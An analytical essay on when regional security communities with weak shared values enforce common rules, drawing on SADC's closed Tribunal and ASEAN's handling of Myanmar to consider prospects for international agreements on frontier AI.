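# When regional security communities with weak shared values can enforce common rules, and what this implies for agreements on frontier AI

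## Security communities, common rules and enforcement

Most regions have an organisation through which neighbouring states promise to keep the peace and, often, to respect certain standards in governing their own people. These promises look similar on paper, but the consequences of breaking them vary widely. The treaties of the European Union and of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), founded in 1992, both list democracy, human rights and the rule of law among their principles. The EU's court can fine a member government that ignores its judgments. SADC also had a court, which ruled in 2008 that Zimbabwe had broken the treaty by seizing land from white farmers. Zimbabwe's government ignored the ruling, and Nathan's *Synopsis of Community of Insecurity* (2013) recounts that the region's heads of state dissolved the court in 2011. Yet SADC had suspended Madagascar in 2009 after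 a coup, so its leaders were evidently willing to punish a member state.

Scholars of international relations have long asked why some violators of common rules are punished and others are not. The question now matters for AI because any international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of developing them) would have to hold between governments with opposed political systems, chiefly those of the United States and China, which agree on little else.

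### Communities and regimes

A security community is a group of states that confidently expect to settle their disputes with one another without war. Richard Van Wagenen proposed the term in the early 1950s, and the political scientist Karl Deutsch built a theory around it with Van Wagenen and six other colleagues. Their book, *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), studied how certain areas had got rid of war. It wrote of "dependable expectations of peaceful change". Expectations matter because fear of each other's armies can also keep two states from fighting for forty years. Two states form a security community only once neither sees the other as a possible enemy or prepares to fight it, as with the United States and Canada today.

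Deutsch distinguished two kinds of security community. In an amalgamated one, separate states merge under a common government, as the American states did, while in a pluralistic one they keep their legal independence. Only the pluralistic kind bears on treaties, because merged states no longer make treaties with each other.

Deutsch also drew an influential finding about values from his cases. As Nathan summarises it, the states' main political values had to be compatible before a security community could form. Which values counted as the main ones varied by region and depended on the states' domestic politics. Some states with clashing values also formed security communities, because their governments tacitly played those values down and kept them out of politics. So two governments can apparently disagree about important things, provided both keep the disagreement out of their dealings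 with each other. The condition is hard to test, however, because a scholar who decides which values were the main ones only after seeing whether the peace held can make the theory fit any outcome.

Scholars disagree about how much political similarity states need to reconcile. Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, describes Stephen Rock's argument, from a 1989 book on great powers, that states can reconcile only when they have similar political systems and ideologies. Kupchan concludes from his own historical cases that stable peace does not require a particular type of government. In his account, the process starts from strategic need, when a state that lacks the strength to keep opposing a rival makes a concession to it. Trust and a sense of common identity develop later, if at all. On Rock's view, states with opposed systems must wait for one side to change its politics, whereas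 on Kupchan's they can start when one of them feels overstretched. However, Kupchan's argument concerns how rivals become friends, which is a good deal more than an arms agreement requires.

In *Security Communities* (1998), which revived Deutsch's idea after decades of neglect, Adler and Barnett take an intermediate position. They think shared understandings are necessary but leave open which ones. Liberal democracy is the usual candidate, but they suggest that a shared commitment to economic development, like that found in Southeast Asia, might conceivably also serve. They add that anyone who claims a particular set of ideas produces peace has to demonstrate it.

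Adler and Barnett also sort pluralistic communities by how closely their members are bound together. Members of a loosely coupled community meet Deutsch's minimum, which is that they expect no attack from one another and consistently practise restraint. Members of a tightly coupled community also habitually aid one another through some form of collective security system, and they accept a system of rule between a sovereign state and a central regional government. The signs of tight coupling include open borders for each other's citizens, integrated armed forces and shared legal authority.

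Scholars disagree about whether a security community also requires peace inside its member states. Nathan (2004), in *Security Communities and the Problem of Domestic Instability*, argues that it does, because people living through a civil war are not secure in any ordinary sense and because civil wars spill across borders. Nathan cites a scholar who in 1998 described the Great Lakes region of central Africa as an embryonic security community because Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo were allies. That August, Uganda and Rwanda moved to overthrow the Congolese government, and over the next two years they fought pitched battles with each other on Congolese soil. The case shows that an alliance is not necessarily a security community. For the study of treaties, though, a definition that covers only peace between states works better, because it separates whether neighbours fight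 from how each one governs itself.

Many states keep rules with neighbours they do not trust. They do so through a security regime, a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures that lets states restrain themselves because they expect others to do the same. Nathan (2004), in *The absence of common values and failure of common security*, compares this concept with Deutsch's security community. The main difference is that members of a regime hold back for as long as they believe the others are doing so, whereas members of a community no longer consider force an option. The classic regime is the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers of the nineteenth century moderated their rivalry because they expected each other to do the same. Regimes can be unwritten, since the standard definition, used in Keohane (1982), *The demand for international regimes*, covers implicit as well as explicit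 rules. Common rules, in the sense that matters for enforcement, are narrower. They are written obligations that bind all members of a group on security or on how members are governed.

Governments do not always use these labels carefully. In 2003 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced that it would build an "ASEAN Security Community". According to Collins, the association has only ever been a security regime, so its members' good record of keeping its norms is no evidence of community. Tan, in *ASEAN at 46* (2013), similarly rates it a qualified success as a regime. *The Paradox of ASEAN Security Community* (Rosyidin, 2024) contrasts the association's professed culture of peace with its members' arms build-up. A group whose governments share few values will probably be a security regime at best, even if its leaders call it a community.

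### Complying with a rule and enforcing it

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. Enforcement is when the group or individual members impose a cost on a member that breaks the rule. SADC's Mutual Defence Pact of 2003 shows that states can comply with a rule too weak to enforce. Its members quarrelled over the text for years and, Nathan writes, had diluted it so far by the time they approved it that each state could take part in collective action in whatever manner it thought appropriate. A government that sends a token contribution therefore complies fully, and the other members have no breach to punish.

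Enforcement can also fail to produce compliance. When SADC's security body threatened force against the leaders of the Madagascar coup, the threat helped them rally popular support against outside interference.

Adler and Barnett write that a group that relies heavily on enforcement is "probably not a security community", because members of a real community follow the rules because they accept them and see them as part of who they are. But they also expect both law and enforcement to become more international in tightly coupled communities. If both claims hold, the strongest courts and penalties will be found among the states that need them least. Anyone who simply compared groups with and without strong courts would then credit the courts with good behaviour that had other causes.

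Their account of the early stages is more encouraging for rivals. They suggest that states that do not yet trust one another will often set up third parties to observe whether each is keeping its promises. As trust grows, governments rely on these monitors less and may dismantle them. Verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means whether a state is keeping a rule, therefore belongs to the period before a security community forms. On this account, states need not like each other first, but they must want something from the arrangement.

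### Three conditions and a rival explanation

Nathan attributes SADC's failures to three weaknesses at the national level, which suggest three conditions a group might have to meet before it can enforce common rules. The first, and for Nathan the most important, is shared values, meaning that governments agree on how states should be ruled at home and how force should be used abroad. The second is that members accept limits on their sovereignty by giving a joint body or other states some rights to make decisions or carry out inspections. The third is state capacity, the administrative, financial and military ability to carry out what they have agreed.

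The rival explanation does not depend on shared values. Jervis (1978) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats than if both do, to work out when states will cooperate despite mutual suspicion. Cooperation becomes more likely when a state gains little by exploiting its partner and loses little by being exploited, when mutual cooperation brings large gains and mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. One can add detection and exit to these conditions. A state that spots cheating early loses less by it, and a cheat that can leave the agreement without penalty has little to fear from the other members. On this view, SADC's leaders spared Zimbabwe because punishing it would have done them more harm than good, and other governments might have done the same whatever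 their politics.

These explanations are hard to separate. Nathan observes that undemocratic governments in the region were naturally unwilling to criticise undemocratic practices in neighbouring states. That reluctance could reflect either their values or the self-interest of rulers who might be criticised next. Cases where the two explanations predict different things are more informative. If governments with very similar values still declined to punish one another, that would count against the view that shared values are enough. If governments with little in common kept a demanding rule for years, that would count against the view that shared values are necessary.

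### Five questions for any set of rules

Statements of principle are a poor guide to whether a group enforces its rules. The following questions, asked about a particular rule and violation, are more useful.

1. What does the rule demand? A precise ban on a type of weapon gives the other members something definite to check. A promise to respect democracy leaves room for argument, and some promises, like the one in SADC's defence pact, are nearly impossible to break.
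2. Who checks? It may be international inspectors, the other members' intelligence services or nobody at all. Soldiers who stage a coup generally announce it themselves, whereas a government with a secret weapons programme will try to hide it, so rules on arms depend on verification much more than rules against coups do.
3. Who decides that a member has broken the rule? Some groups leave this to a court and others to a vote of governments. Many use a consensus rule, under which any member can block a decision. Unless the treaty excludes the accused state from the vote, that state can veto the finding against itself.
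4. What happened to the violator? The powers listed in a treaty matter less than what the members did when the time came. They may have opted for suspension, which bars a member from some or all meetings and votes without expelling it, or for trade sanctions or military force. Sometimes they did nothing.
5. What does leaving cost? Exit, or lawful withdrawal, is a way out of any penalty that depends on membership. A government that can credibly threaten to leave may also frighten the others out of punishing it. If membership brings market access or protection that the government cannot find elsewhere, the threat is much weaker.

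### Why look at cases outside AI

Governments have no track record of catching and punishing one another for breaking rules on frontier AI, so evidence about enforcement has to come from other subjects. Regional groups and arms agreements are the obvious sources because their members made written promises, some broke them, and the consequences are on record. In theory, the lessons need not be limited to neighbours. Adler and Barnett argue that communities can form between states that share no border, citing Australia's place among the Western states thousands of miles away.

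The evidence has serious limits. Only a handful of cases are well documented, and the groups also differ in wealth, history, size and outside patrons, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of shared values. A pattern across six or seven groups might suggest which explanation is more plausible, but it could not give the odds that an AI agreement would hold.

The stakes in these regional disputes are also smaller than they would be in an agreement on frontier AI. Zimbabwe's government gained land and political advantage by defying a regional court, but no neighbour had to fear for its survival. A state that secretly trained a far more capable AI model might gain a military or economic lead that its rivals feared they could never close. In Jervis's terms, states would gain much more from exploiting others and lose much more from being exploited, so cooperation would be harder. The violator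 might also be far stronger. SADC's larger members could suspend Madagascar with little harm to themselves, but there is no comparable way to discipline the United States or China.

Finally, the older technologies develop more slowly than AI. A uranium enrichment plant takes years to build and stays in one place, while developers can train a new AI model in months and copy it in minutes. An inspection schedule that would catch a nuclear violation early could miss an AI violation until after the violator had got what it wanted.

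## Southern Africa: the SADC security organ and the closed tribunal

The governments that founded SADC in August 1992 had reason to expect a quieter region. The Cold War was over, and South Africa, whose apartheid government had spent years attacking and destabilising its neighbours, was moving towards majority rule. Those neighbours had worked together through the Frontline States, an informal coalition that set no binding rules and whose presidents talked directly to one another in a crisis. SADC's founders went further by writing democracy and human rights into the treaty, providing for a court, and setting out to build a regional security body.

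### Ten years of argument over a security body

In July 1994 SADC's secretariat, a small staff based in Botswana, convened ministers, officials, parliamentarians and campaigners in Windhoek, Namibia. The participants recommended a formal security sector inside SADC and an independent human rights commission. The Frontline States disliked the plan and proposed a separate, informal body outside the secretariat's control. Zimbabwe wanted its permanent chair to be the region's longest-serving head of state, who was Zimbabwe's own president, Robert Mugabe.

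The heads of state, who meet every year as SADC's summit, left the disagreement unresolved. In June 1996 they launched the SADC Organ on Politics, Defence and Security and made Mugabe its first chair. The chair was supposed to rotate annually, but Mugabe kept it until 2001. The Organ was also meant to operate at the level of heads of state while staying independent of SADC's other structures, so the summit and the Organ could both claim responsibility for the same conflict. Nelson Mandela, who chaired the summit for part of this period, threatened to resign unless the Organ answered to SADC.

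Nathan thinks this quarrel over structure came from a deeper disagreement about the use of force. Botswana, Mauritius, Mozambique, South Africa and Tanzania wanted the Organ to rely mainly on diplomacy. Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe wanted a mutual defence pact, and Mugabe spoke of a "kind of North Atlantic Treaty Organisation for the region". The first group feared that such a pact would draw them into other countries' wars before they had time to think.

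The diplomatic camp got most of what it wanted in the written agreement. Swaziland's foreign minister, Albert Shabangu, pushed the other ministers towards an agreed text in 1999 and 2000, and the summit approved the Protocol on Politics, Defence and Security Co-operation in August 2001. Under the protocol the Organ answers to the summit, which may take enforcement action only after peaceful means have failed and only with the UN Security Council's authorisation. At the end of 2003 the protocol still lacked one of the nine ratifications it needed to take effect.

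The Mutual Defence Pact followed in August 2003. It lets each state choose its own contribution and treats an armed attack on one member as a threat to regional peace, which is weaker than treating it as an attack on all. In April 1999, without formally telling SADC, Angola, Congo, Namibia and Zimbabwe had already signed a firmer treaty that treats an attack on one as an attack on the others. Nathan attributes this treaty to the trust that Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe built as allies in the Frontline States and to their similar policies since. However, the four signatories were also fighting on the same side of a war at the time, which would have been reason enough to sign.

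### Congo and Lesotho, 1998

SADC admitted the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1997. The country fell far short of the treaty's democratic principles, but it had minerals, water and the potential to supply the region with hydroelectric power. On 2 August 1998 rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda rose against President Laurent Kabila, who asked SADC for help.

Six days later Mugabe convened a meeting of African heads of state at Victoria Falls and left out South Africa, although it held the chair of SADC. On 18 August, after a meeting of ministers in Harare, he declared that SADC had unanimously agreed to help Kabila. Zimbabwe, Angola and Namibia announced the next day that they would send troops on SADC's behalf. Only a handful of members had attended these meetings, and the ministers had no mandate to start a military operation. Mandela called an emergency summit in Pretoria on 23 August,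 which demanded a ceasefire, but Mugabe stayed away. In September Mandela unexpectedly declared that SADC supported the intervention after all, apparently to restore the appearance of unity. South African ministers still insisted that their own soldiers would go only under the UN.

That same month, two members of the diplomatic camp used force themselves. South Africa and Botswana sent troops into Lesotho, a kingdom surrounded by South Africa, after its prime minister asked for help against a mutiny. Eight South African soldiers and an estimated 58 Lesotho soldiers died, and crowds sacked much of the capital. South Africa also claimed to be acting for SADC, but the summit had not authorised this operation either.

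Nathan regards Lesotho as an exception to South Africa's usual policy and Congo as typical of both camps. He may be right, but the two cases also fit a simpler explanation, that each government used force where it had something to protect and expected to win. In both cases, states acted in SADC's name without permission, and the other members did not penalize them.

### The land case

The Zimbabwe crisis began in 2000, when Mugabe's government, facing possible defeat in an election, turned to violence and vote-rigging against the opposition and backed the invasion of white-owned farms. The summit mostly responded with declarations of solidarity, but it wavered for a time. In September 2001 a SADC task group of heads of state condemned the decline of the rule of law, and in 2002 the summit replaced Mugabe as deputy chair, which stopped him from becoming chair the following year. By 2003 it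 was again declaring its solidarity and condemning Western sanctions.

The farmers then went to SADC's court, the Tribunal, which had opened in Windhoek in 2005. Unusually, private individuals could sue a member state there without its consent once they had exhausted their remedies at home. William Michael Campbell and his farming company filed their case on 11 October 2007. They challenged Amendment 17, a 2005 change to Zimbabwe's constitution that gave the state ownership of listed farmland, paid owners only for improvements, and barred the courts from hearing any challenge. In December the Tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to leave Campbell on his farm while the case went on. Seventy-seven others joined the case and got the same protection. On 20 June 2008 the farmers complained to the Tribunal that Zimbabwe was ignoring these interim orders. The judges agreed and reported this to the summit.

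In *Campbell v. Zimbabwe* (2008), Zimbabwe's lawyers told the SADC Tribunal that the treaty only listed principles, and that the judges had no standards to apply because SADC had never adopted a protocol on human rights or land reform. They also argued that white farmers held most of the good land because of colonial history, so taking land mainly from them corrected an injustice and was not racism. The judges replied that the treaty obliges members to act in accordance with human rights and the rule of law, and that this was enough. They held unanimously that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to a court and owed them compensation. By four votes to one, they also found racial discrimination, although the majority added that there would have been none if the criteria had been objective, the compensation fair and the recipients genuinely poor. They ordered Zimbabwe to protect the farmers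 still on their land and to pay compensation by 30 June 2009 to three who had already lost theirs.

*Off the beaten track into the savannah*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the judges were wrong because a company cannot suffer race discrimination and shareholders generally cannot claim for property taken from their company. Even if this is right, the tribunal had the power to decide the case, and Zimbabwe had appeared before it and nominated one of its judges.

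### Harare's refusal and the summit's choice

Mugabe called the judgment an "exercise in futility". Youth militia who wanted the case withdrawn had already beaten Campbell in 2008, and he died of his injuries in 2011. The Tribunal ruled twice more that Zimbabwe was in breach. In 2009 the justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, announced that Zimbabwe no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction because too few members had ratified its protocol. Nathan's *The Disbanding of the SADC Tribunal* points out that the summit had dropped that requirement in 2001, with Mugabe's signature, and that Zimbabwe was one of the states that had failed to ratify.

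In 2010, Zimbabwe's High Court accepted that the Tribunal had jurisdiction and that Zimbabwe should normally obey it. But the judge refused to register the Campbell ruling because enforcing it would have contradicted the constitution and meant evicting most of the people who had received land. Nathan cites a study by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, which found that governments are least likely to carry out human rights rulings that require sweeping changes of law and most likely to carry out those that require payment to a few victims. The Campbell ruling required sweeping changes of law, and obeying it would have meant undoing the government's central policy.

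The Tribunal could not enforce its rulings; its protocol allowed it only to report defiance to the summit for "appropriate action". It reported Zimbabwe three times, and each time the summit declined to act. Chinamasa lobbied the region's other justice ministers, and in August 2010 the heads of state suspended the court for six months pending a review. The reviewer, a legal scholar at Cambridge, concluded that SADC had lawfully established the Tribunal and that its decisions were binding. According to *Revival of SADC Tribunal must be in good faith* (Mbofana, 2026), the region's justice ministers met in April 2011 and recommended reappointing or replacing the judges.

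In May 2011 the summit instead barred the court from hearing any case, old or new, and declined to reappoint or replace judges whose terms had ended, leaving it too few judges to sit. The judges protested that this dissolved the court in all but name. tralac, a trade-law research centre in South Africa, notes that the leaders never formally abolished the court, which later became important to those trying to revive it.

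A South African court did impose a financial cost on Zimbabwe. In 2011 the court, in Pretoria, allowed some of the farmers to recover the legal costs that the Tribunal had awarded them by having Zimbabwean government property in South Africa seized and sold. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2012. The sum was small compared with the value of the farms, but the court did not need a vote of the summit, and Zimbabwe could not block it by lobbying other governments.

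### What replaced the court

In August 2014 the summit adopted a new protocol for the Tribunal. *The Role of the SADC Tribunal in Promoting Human Right* identifies two main changes: individuals would no longer be able to bring cases, leaving only disputes between states, and the court would lose its power over human rights. Such a court could have heard the land case only if another government had brought it, and none of Zimbabwe's neighbours had been willing even to support the judgment.

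The protocol needs ratification by two-thirds of the members. Zimbabwe was the first to ratify, in 2016, according to the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights (2017). Its vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, explained that access for individuals was inconsistent with national sovereignty. In South Africa, by contrast, the Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had taken part in a scheme to silence the Tribunal and ordered the removal of the country's signature from the protocol.

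Reviving the Tribunal was on the agenda when the justice ministers met at Victoria Falls in June 2026. Saai, a South African farmers' lobby, urged them simply to appoint judges, in a statement carried by Zimbabwe Situation (*Saai reiterates request to reappoint judges to the SADC Tribunal*). Mbofana made the same case and warned that another round of ratification would delay the court indefinitely.

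Meanwhile, SADC has kept a different court running. The SADC Administrative Tribunal handles employment disputes between SADC and its staff and has no power over how members treat their citizens. Six new judges joined it on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *SADC Administrative Tribunal Honours Outgoing Justices and Swears in New Members* (2026).

### Nathan's explanation

Nathan traces all this to the three national weaknesses from the previous section. The first is a lack of common values, which he sees in two separate divisions. Democracies and authoritarian governments disagreed about how to rule, and the two camps in the Organ disagreed about when to use force. A group without common values has nothing to base its rules on. Members break the rules that conflict with their own policies, and authoritarian members will not carry out a mandate to promote democracy.

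The second weakness is members' reluctance to limit their sovereignty. In 1996 the secretariat proposed that the Organ monitor members' records on human rights and democracy. Ministers refused, and would let it monitor only whether states had ratified international conventions. By 2000 they had removed even that. Nathan gives several reasons for this reluctance. Many of these states had won independence recently and with great sacrifice. Their sovereignty was also weak, since they struggled to control their borders, collect taxes or govern remote areas, and they did not want regional bodies to weaken it further. No state readily accepts binding decisions from partners whose values it does not share, so the second weakness partly follows from the first.

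The third is weak state capacity. In 1999 SADC's economies together produced about $180 billion, of which only $47 billion came from members other than South Africa. Governments that cannot coordinate their own ministries have trouble coordinating with thirteen other governments. By SADC's own estimate, only a fifth of its 470 projects were properly regional ten years after its founding.

To explain why these states kept trying, Nathan distinguishes two things that a regional organisation needs. The "external logic" is the interests that make membership worthwhile, such as trade, shared rivers, disease control and protection from neighbours' wars. The "internal logic" is the match between members' norms at home and abroad, which produces enough trust for them to accept constraints. He compares the first to fuel and the second to glue, and argues that SADC had plenty of the first but very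 little of the second.

Nathan argues that a group's members need to agree on more as the subject becomes more politically sensitive and as they move from cooperating to coordinating to integrating. They also need more agreement for a formal regime with binding rules than for an informal association. This helps explain why SADC's police chiefs and armed forces worked together on technical matters throughout the years when their presidents could not agree on the Organ. It also helps explain how the Frontline States held together on little more than shared opposition to apartheid and colonialism, since they never tried to regulate one another. But nobody can measure in advance how much agreement a group needs, so one can always explain a failure by saying that the group had too little.

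Since 1992, Article 33 of the SADC treaty has let the summit impose sanctions on members that persistently neglect their obligations or undermine SADC's principles, but the summit never used it against Zimbabwe. *SADC strengthens regional cooperation through new legal instruments* (SAnews, 2026) reports that in August 2026 four leaders, including Zimbabwe's president, Mnangagwa, signed an amendment to the article that lets the summit suspend a member four or more years behind on its payments. Leaders who would not accept penalties over how they govern accepted them over money, as Nathan's threshold would predict. The interest-based explanation predicts this too, because every member that pays gains when the others pay, and missed payments are easy to detect.

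### How far the explanation holds

Nathan knows these events unusually well because he took part in some of them. He was a part-time adviser to SADC's executive secretary from 1994 to 1996, to South Africa's deputy defence minister from 1994 to 1999, and to Swaziland's foreign minister in 1999 and 2000, while that minister was brokering the protocol. From 2007 he helped to design SADC's mediation bodies. His access is valuable because SADC publishes little about its disagreements. *Community of insecurity*, a review of his 2012 book from the South African conflict-resolution centre ACCORD, praises that access but finds the book one-sided. His work for South Africa's government, which led the diplomatic camp, and his self-described "unabashedly democratic" standpoint also matter in judging his account.

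His facts are solid, but some of them fit his theory badly. If domestic values drove the response to Zimbabwe, the democracies should have opposed Mugabe. After the violent election of 2008, Botswana, Malawi, Mauritius and Tanzania wanted him out, while Angola, Congo, Mozambique, Namibia and South Africa protected him. The following year, Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political liberty, rated four SADC states as free: Botswana and Mauritius, which had opposed Mugabe, and Namibia and South Africa, which had protected him.

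Nathan attributes South Africa's choice to solidarity. The region's ruling parties had fought colonialism and apartheid together, and their leaders saw Western criticism of Zimbabwe as a continuation of that domination. He writes that SADC has a hierarchy of values, in which sovereignty and solidarity between governments rank above human rights. The members therefore did have strong common values, but those values favoured protecting Zimbabwe. Nathan concedes part of this in *How Should the Peace and Security Performance of SADC Be Evaluated?*, where he calls solidarity a weak exception because it helps only against outsiders, not in disputes between southern African states. His point is fair, but for a theory of enforcement the case still means that shared values help only if the rule in question expresses them.

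The interest-based explanation fits the Tribunal better, and much of the evidence for it comes from Nathan. SADC expected foreign donors to supply 72 percent of its $83 million budget in 2011. In the late 1990s those donors had threatened to cut their funding and called for a mechanism to settle disputes, and a British judge paid by the European Community helped to draft the court's protocol. Ariranga Pillay, the Tribunal's last president, believed that the leaders had wanted the money and got "the shock of their lives" when the judges took the treaty seriously. The governments signed to secure donor funding and because they expected no penalty for breaking their commitments. Once the court threatened real consequences, all of them were at risk, since citizens in any member state could sue their own government next.

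Criticising Zimbabwe also carried risks. Botswana did so consistently, and by 2008 it had moved troops and artillery to the border while Harare accused it of arming insurgents. Other governments had trade and joint projects to protect.

Interests explain the Organ's troubles less well. All the members wanted a security body and spent scarce money and years of diplomacy on it, and the quarrel damaged their relations. Nathan says that interests varied more within each camp than between the camps, and that Zimbabwe and South Africa had a similar mix of economic and strategic motives in Congo. If so, something else divided them, most plausibly their different beliefs about the use of force. But he makes this claim in one paragraph without measuring the interests, and the personal rivalry between Mugabe and Mandela, which he treats as secondary, could explain some of the deadlock.

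### The argument from leadership

Elling Tjønneland of Norway's Chr. Michelsen Institute accepts much of this diagnosis but thinks Nathan overstates it. In *Making sense of the Southern African Development Community* (2013), he argues that SADC has real prospects of progress. He writes that European integration shows how much regional leadership matters, and that South Africa and like-minded states could still move SADC forward. He expects shared interests to build trust gradually, with some members going faster than others.

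Nathan replies that there is no evidence for this hope, since South Africa had declined to lead and its foreign ministry was itself short of capacity. The two agree that the risk of war between SADC states has fallen greatly, and Nathan also thinks the Organ could work if a core group of democracies put resources into it and pressed the others. They mainly disagree about whether a strong state would use its strength this way without first sharing values with the rest.

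Events in Madagascar give Tjønneland some support. When a coup in March 2009 brought Andry Rajoelina to power, the Organ threatened force. Its chair was King Mswati of Swaziland, an absolute monarch, and Mugabe backed the threat. South Africa became chair of the summit in June and steered SADC to mediation. The mediators blundered repeatedly, but Madagascar held elections in 2013 in which neither Rajoelina nor the man he had overthrown ran, and SADC readmitted the country the next year. This is the clearest case of SADC enforcing a rule about how members are governed. A shared belief in democracy cannot explain it, because the members keenest on force were two of the least democratic. Any ruler has an interest in discouraging coups, and Madagascar was a poor island with little power to retaliate.

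### Mozambique, eastern Congo and a second coup

In July 2021 SADC sent troops to northern Mozambique, where Islamist insurgents had overrun several towns. In December 2023 it sent a second force, mainly from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, to eastern Congo to fight the M23 rebels, whom UN experts accuse Rwanda of backing. The host governments invited both missions, and SADC formally approved them, as it had not done for either intervention of 1998. South Africa, which had opposed the 1998 intervention in Congo, supplied soldiers for both missions. Members had therefore learned to act together on the use of force, which had looked unlikely when they were split into the two camps Nathan describes.

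But neither mission limited any state's sovereignty, since the hosts had asked for help against rebels, and neither required SADC to punish a member. Lack of money and military strength did more to end them than differences over values. The Mozambique force left in 2024, short of funds, while Rwandan troops deployed under a separate arrangement stayed on. The Congo force suffered heavy losses when M23 took the city of Goma in January 2025, and the SADC summit ended its mandate that March. Nathan gives state capacity the least attention of his three conditions, but it probably mattered most here.

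In October 2025 soldiers in Madagascar overthrew Rajoelina, who had returned to the presidency by election and was then chairing SADC. This time the summit turned to the Panel of Elders and the Mediation Reference Group, two of the mediation bodies SADC had set up since 2007. Joyce Banda, a former president of Malawi, leads the talks on restoring constitutional order, according to allAfrica's *SADC Panel of Elders and Mediation Reference Group Hold Joint Statutory Meeting* (2026). At the April 2026 meeting, the panel's chairman, former Tanzanian president Jakaya Kikwete, was still asking for enough money to make the mediation system work.

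## Southeast Asia: ASEAN, Myanmar and the Thai–Cambodian border

Southeast Asia's governments never set up a court comparable to the one that Southern Africa's governments created and then closed after it ruled against one of them. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in August 1967, a year after Indonesia ended a low-level war against Malaysia, and they mostly wanted their neighbours to leave them alone. The association now has eleven members, including two communist one-party states, an absolute monarchy, several democracies and, in Myanmar, a government that came to power through a coup.

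### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's founders wrote their basic rules into the *Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia* (1976). Its parties promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, to settle disputes peacefully, and to renounce the threat or use of force. The treaty also provides for a High Council, with one minister from each state, to handle disputes the parties cannot settle themselves. The Council can recommend mediation, an inquiry or conciliation, but it cannot impose anything, and it can take up a dispute only if every state involved agrees.

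Under the *Rules of Procedure of the High Council* (2001), only a state directly involved in a dispute can start a case, and the chair must then get written consent from all the other states involved. The Council can meet only if every Southeast Asian member attends, and it decides by consensus. An accused government can therefore withhold its consent, stay away from the meeting or block the recommendation. No government has ever activated the Council, as ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told The Straits Times (*ASEAN sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes*, 2026).

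The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) gave ASEAN legal personality. Its principles include non-interference as well as democracy, constitutional government and human rights, but it does not specify which prevails when they conflict. Members decide by consultation and consensus. If they cannot agree, Article 20 lets the summit of heads of state and government choose how to reach a decision, although the leaders may need consensus to make that choice. The article also refers any "serious breach of the Charter" to the summit "for decision", but it specifies no penalty, and the Charter has no provision for suspension, expulsion or withdrawal.

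ASEAN's governments chose this arrangement. In January 2007 the leaders endorsed a blueprint by a panel of senior statesmen that rejected unconstitutional changes of government. The Philippine Star's *Asean draft charter rejects unconstutional, undemocratic changes in govt* (2007) quoted Singapore's deputy prime minister, S. Jayakumar, as saying that a rules-based ASEAN would have to monitor whether members complied. The diplomats who drafted the text kept the consensus rule, and their first draft did not mention sanctions, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. It is easy to see why some governments preferred this, since the Charter's signatories included General Thein Sein, prime minister of Myanmar's military government, and Surayud Chulanont, a retired general who became Thailand's prime minister after the 2006 coup.

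ASEAN therefore has no official sanctions policy, unlike the African organisations with which the political scientist Elin Hellquist has compared it. Many of its other commitments are just as loose, including its voluntary guide to AI governance. But it can still punish without a formal list of penalties. *Understanding ASEAN's approach to sanctions against norm breakers*, a study of how the association treated Cambodia and Myanmar, argues that its informality gives leaders a lot of discretion. The study explains their uneven responses by geopolitical preferences, interference from outside the region and concern for legitimacy, none of which is about how closely the members' political values match.

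### Myanmar since the coup

In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, met ASEAN's other leaders that April, and together they agreed the Five-Point Consensus. As CNA's *ASEAN reaffirms engagement with Myanmar, seeks to advance peace plan* (2026) lists them, the points are:

1. an immediate end to violence;
2. dialogue among all parties;
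3. mediation by a special envoy of the ASEAN chair;
4. humanitarian aid through the AHA Centre, ASEAN's disaster-relief agency;
5. a visit by the envoy to meet everyone concerned.

The army went on fighting its opponents. In October 2021 the other members kept Min Aung Hlaing out of their summits and invited Myanmar to send a non-political representative, which it refused to do. Prothom Alo's *ASEAN upgrades ties with China, calls Myanmar part of 'family'* (2021) described the exclusion as an unprecedented snub. But the Sultan of Brunei, who chaired the summits, said that nobody had questioned Myanmar's membership and that ASEAN had respected non-interference.

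The leaders were punishing a general for breaking a promise he had made to them a few months earlier, not enforcing a rule against coups. ASEAN did nothing similar when Thailand's army seized power in 2014.

ASEAN works by consensus, so it could only do this by proceeding without Myanmar's consent. In November 2022, according to The Star's *Five-point consensus remains as valid reference in finding solution for Myanmar* (2022), the leaders declared that the summit would make the final decisions on the plan, "including when consensus cannot be achieved". In September 2023 they also gave Myanmar's 2026 turn to chair ASEAN to the Philippines. Myanmar's foreign ministry protested that meeting without its representative violated the Charter. The complaint had some basis, since the Charter gives members equal rights. But the summit itself decides on breaches of the Charter, so ASEAN's lack of a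 court, which usually protects violators, this time left Myanmar with nowhere to take its complaint.

Two ASEAN diplomats told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Thai site MGR Online (2023), that ASEAN changed the chair because of the fighting in Myanmar and a fear that a Myanmar chairmanship would damage its relations with the United States and the European Union, which did not recognise the military government. So the penalty protected the other members' own interests.

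#### What the penalty cost and what it left alone

Myanmar's rulers lost their seats at ASEAN summits and foreign ministers' meetings, a year as ASEAN chair, and some of the recognition they sought. But Myanmar is still a member, and its officials still take part in ASEAN's other ministerial bodies at every level. In August 2025 it was one of the eight members that sent observers to monitor the ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia.

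The war continued, and the UN estimates that it has killed 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million. ASEAN's leaders have found the plan failing year after year. In an October 2024 draft statement, which AFP saw and MGR Online (2024) reported, they judged Myanmar's efforts badly inadequate. In their October 2025 review they complained of a lack of substantive progress, and in May 2026 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said he had seen no progress at all.

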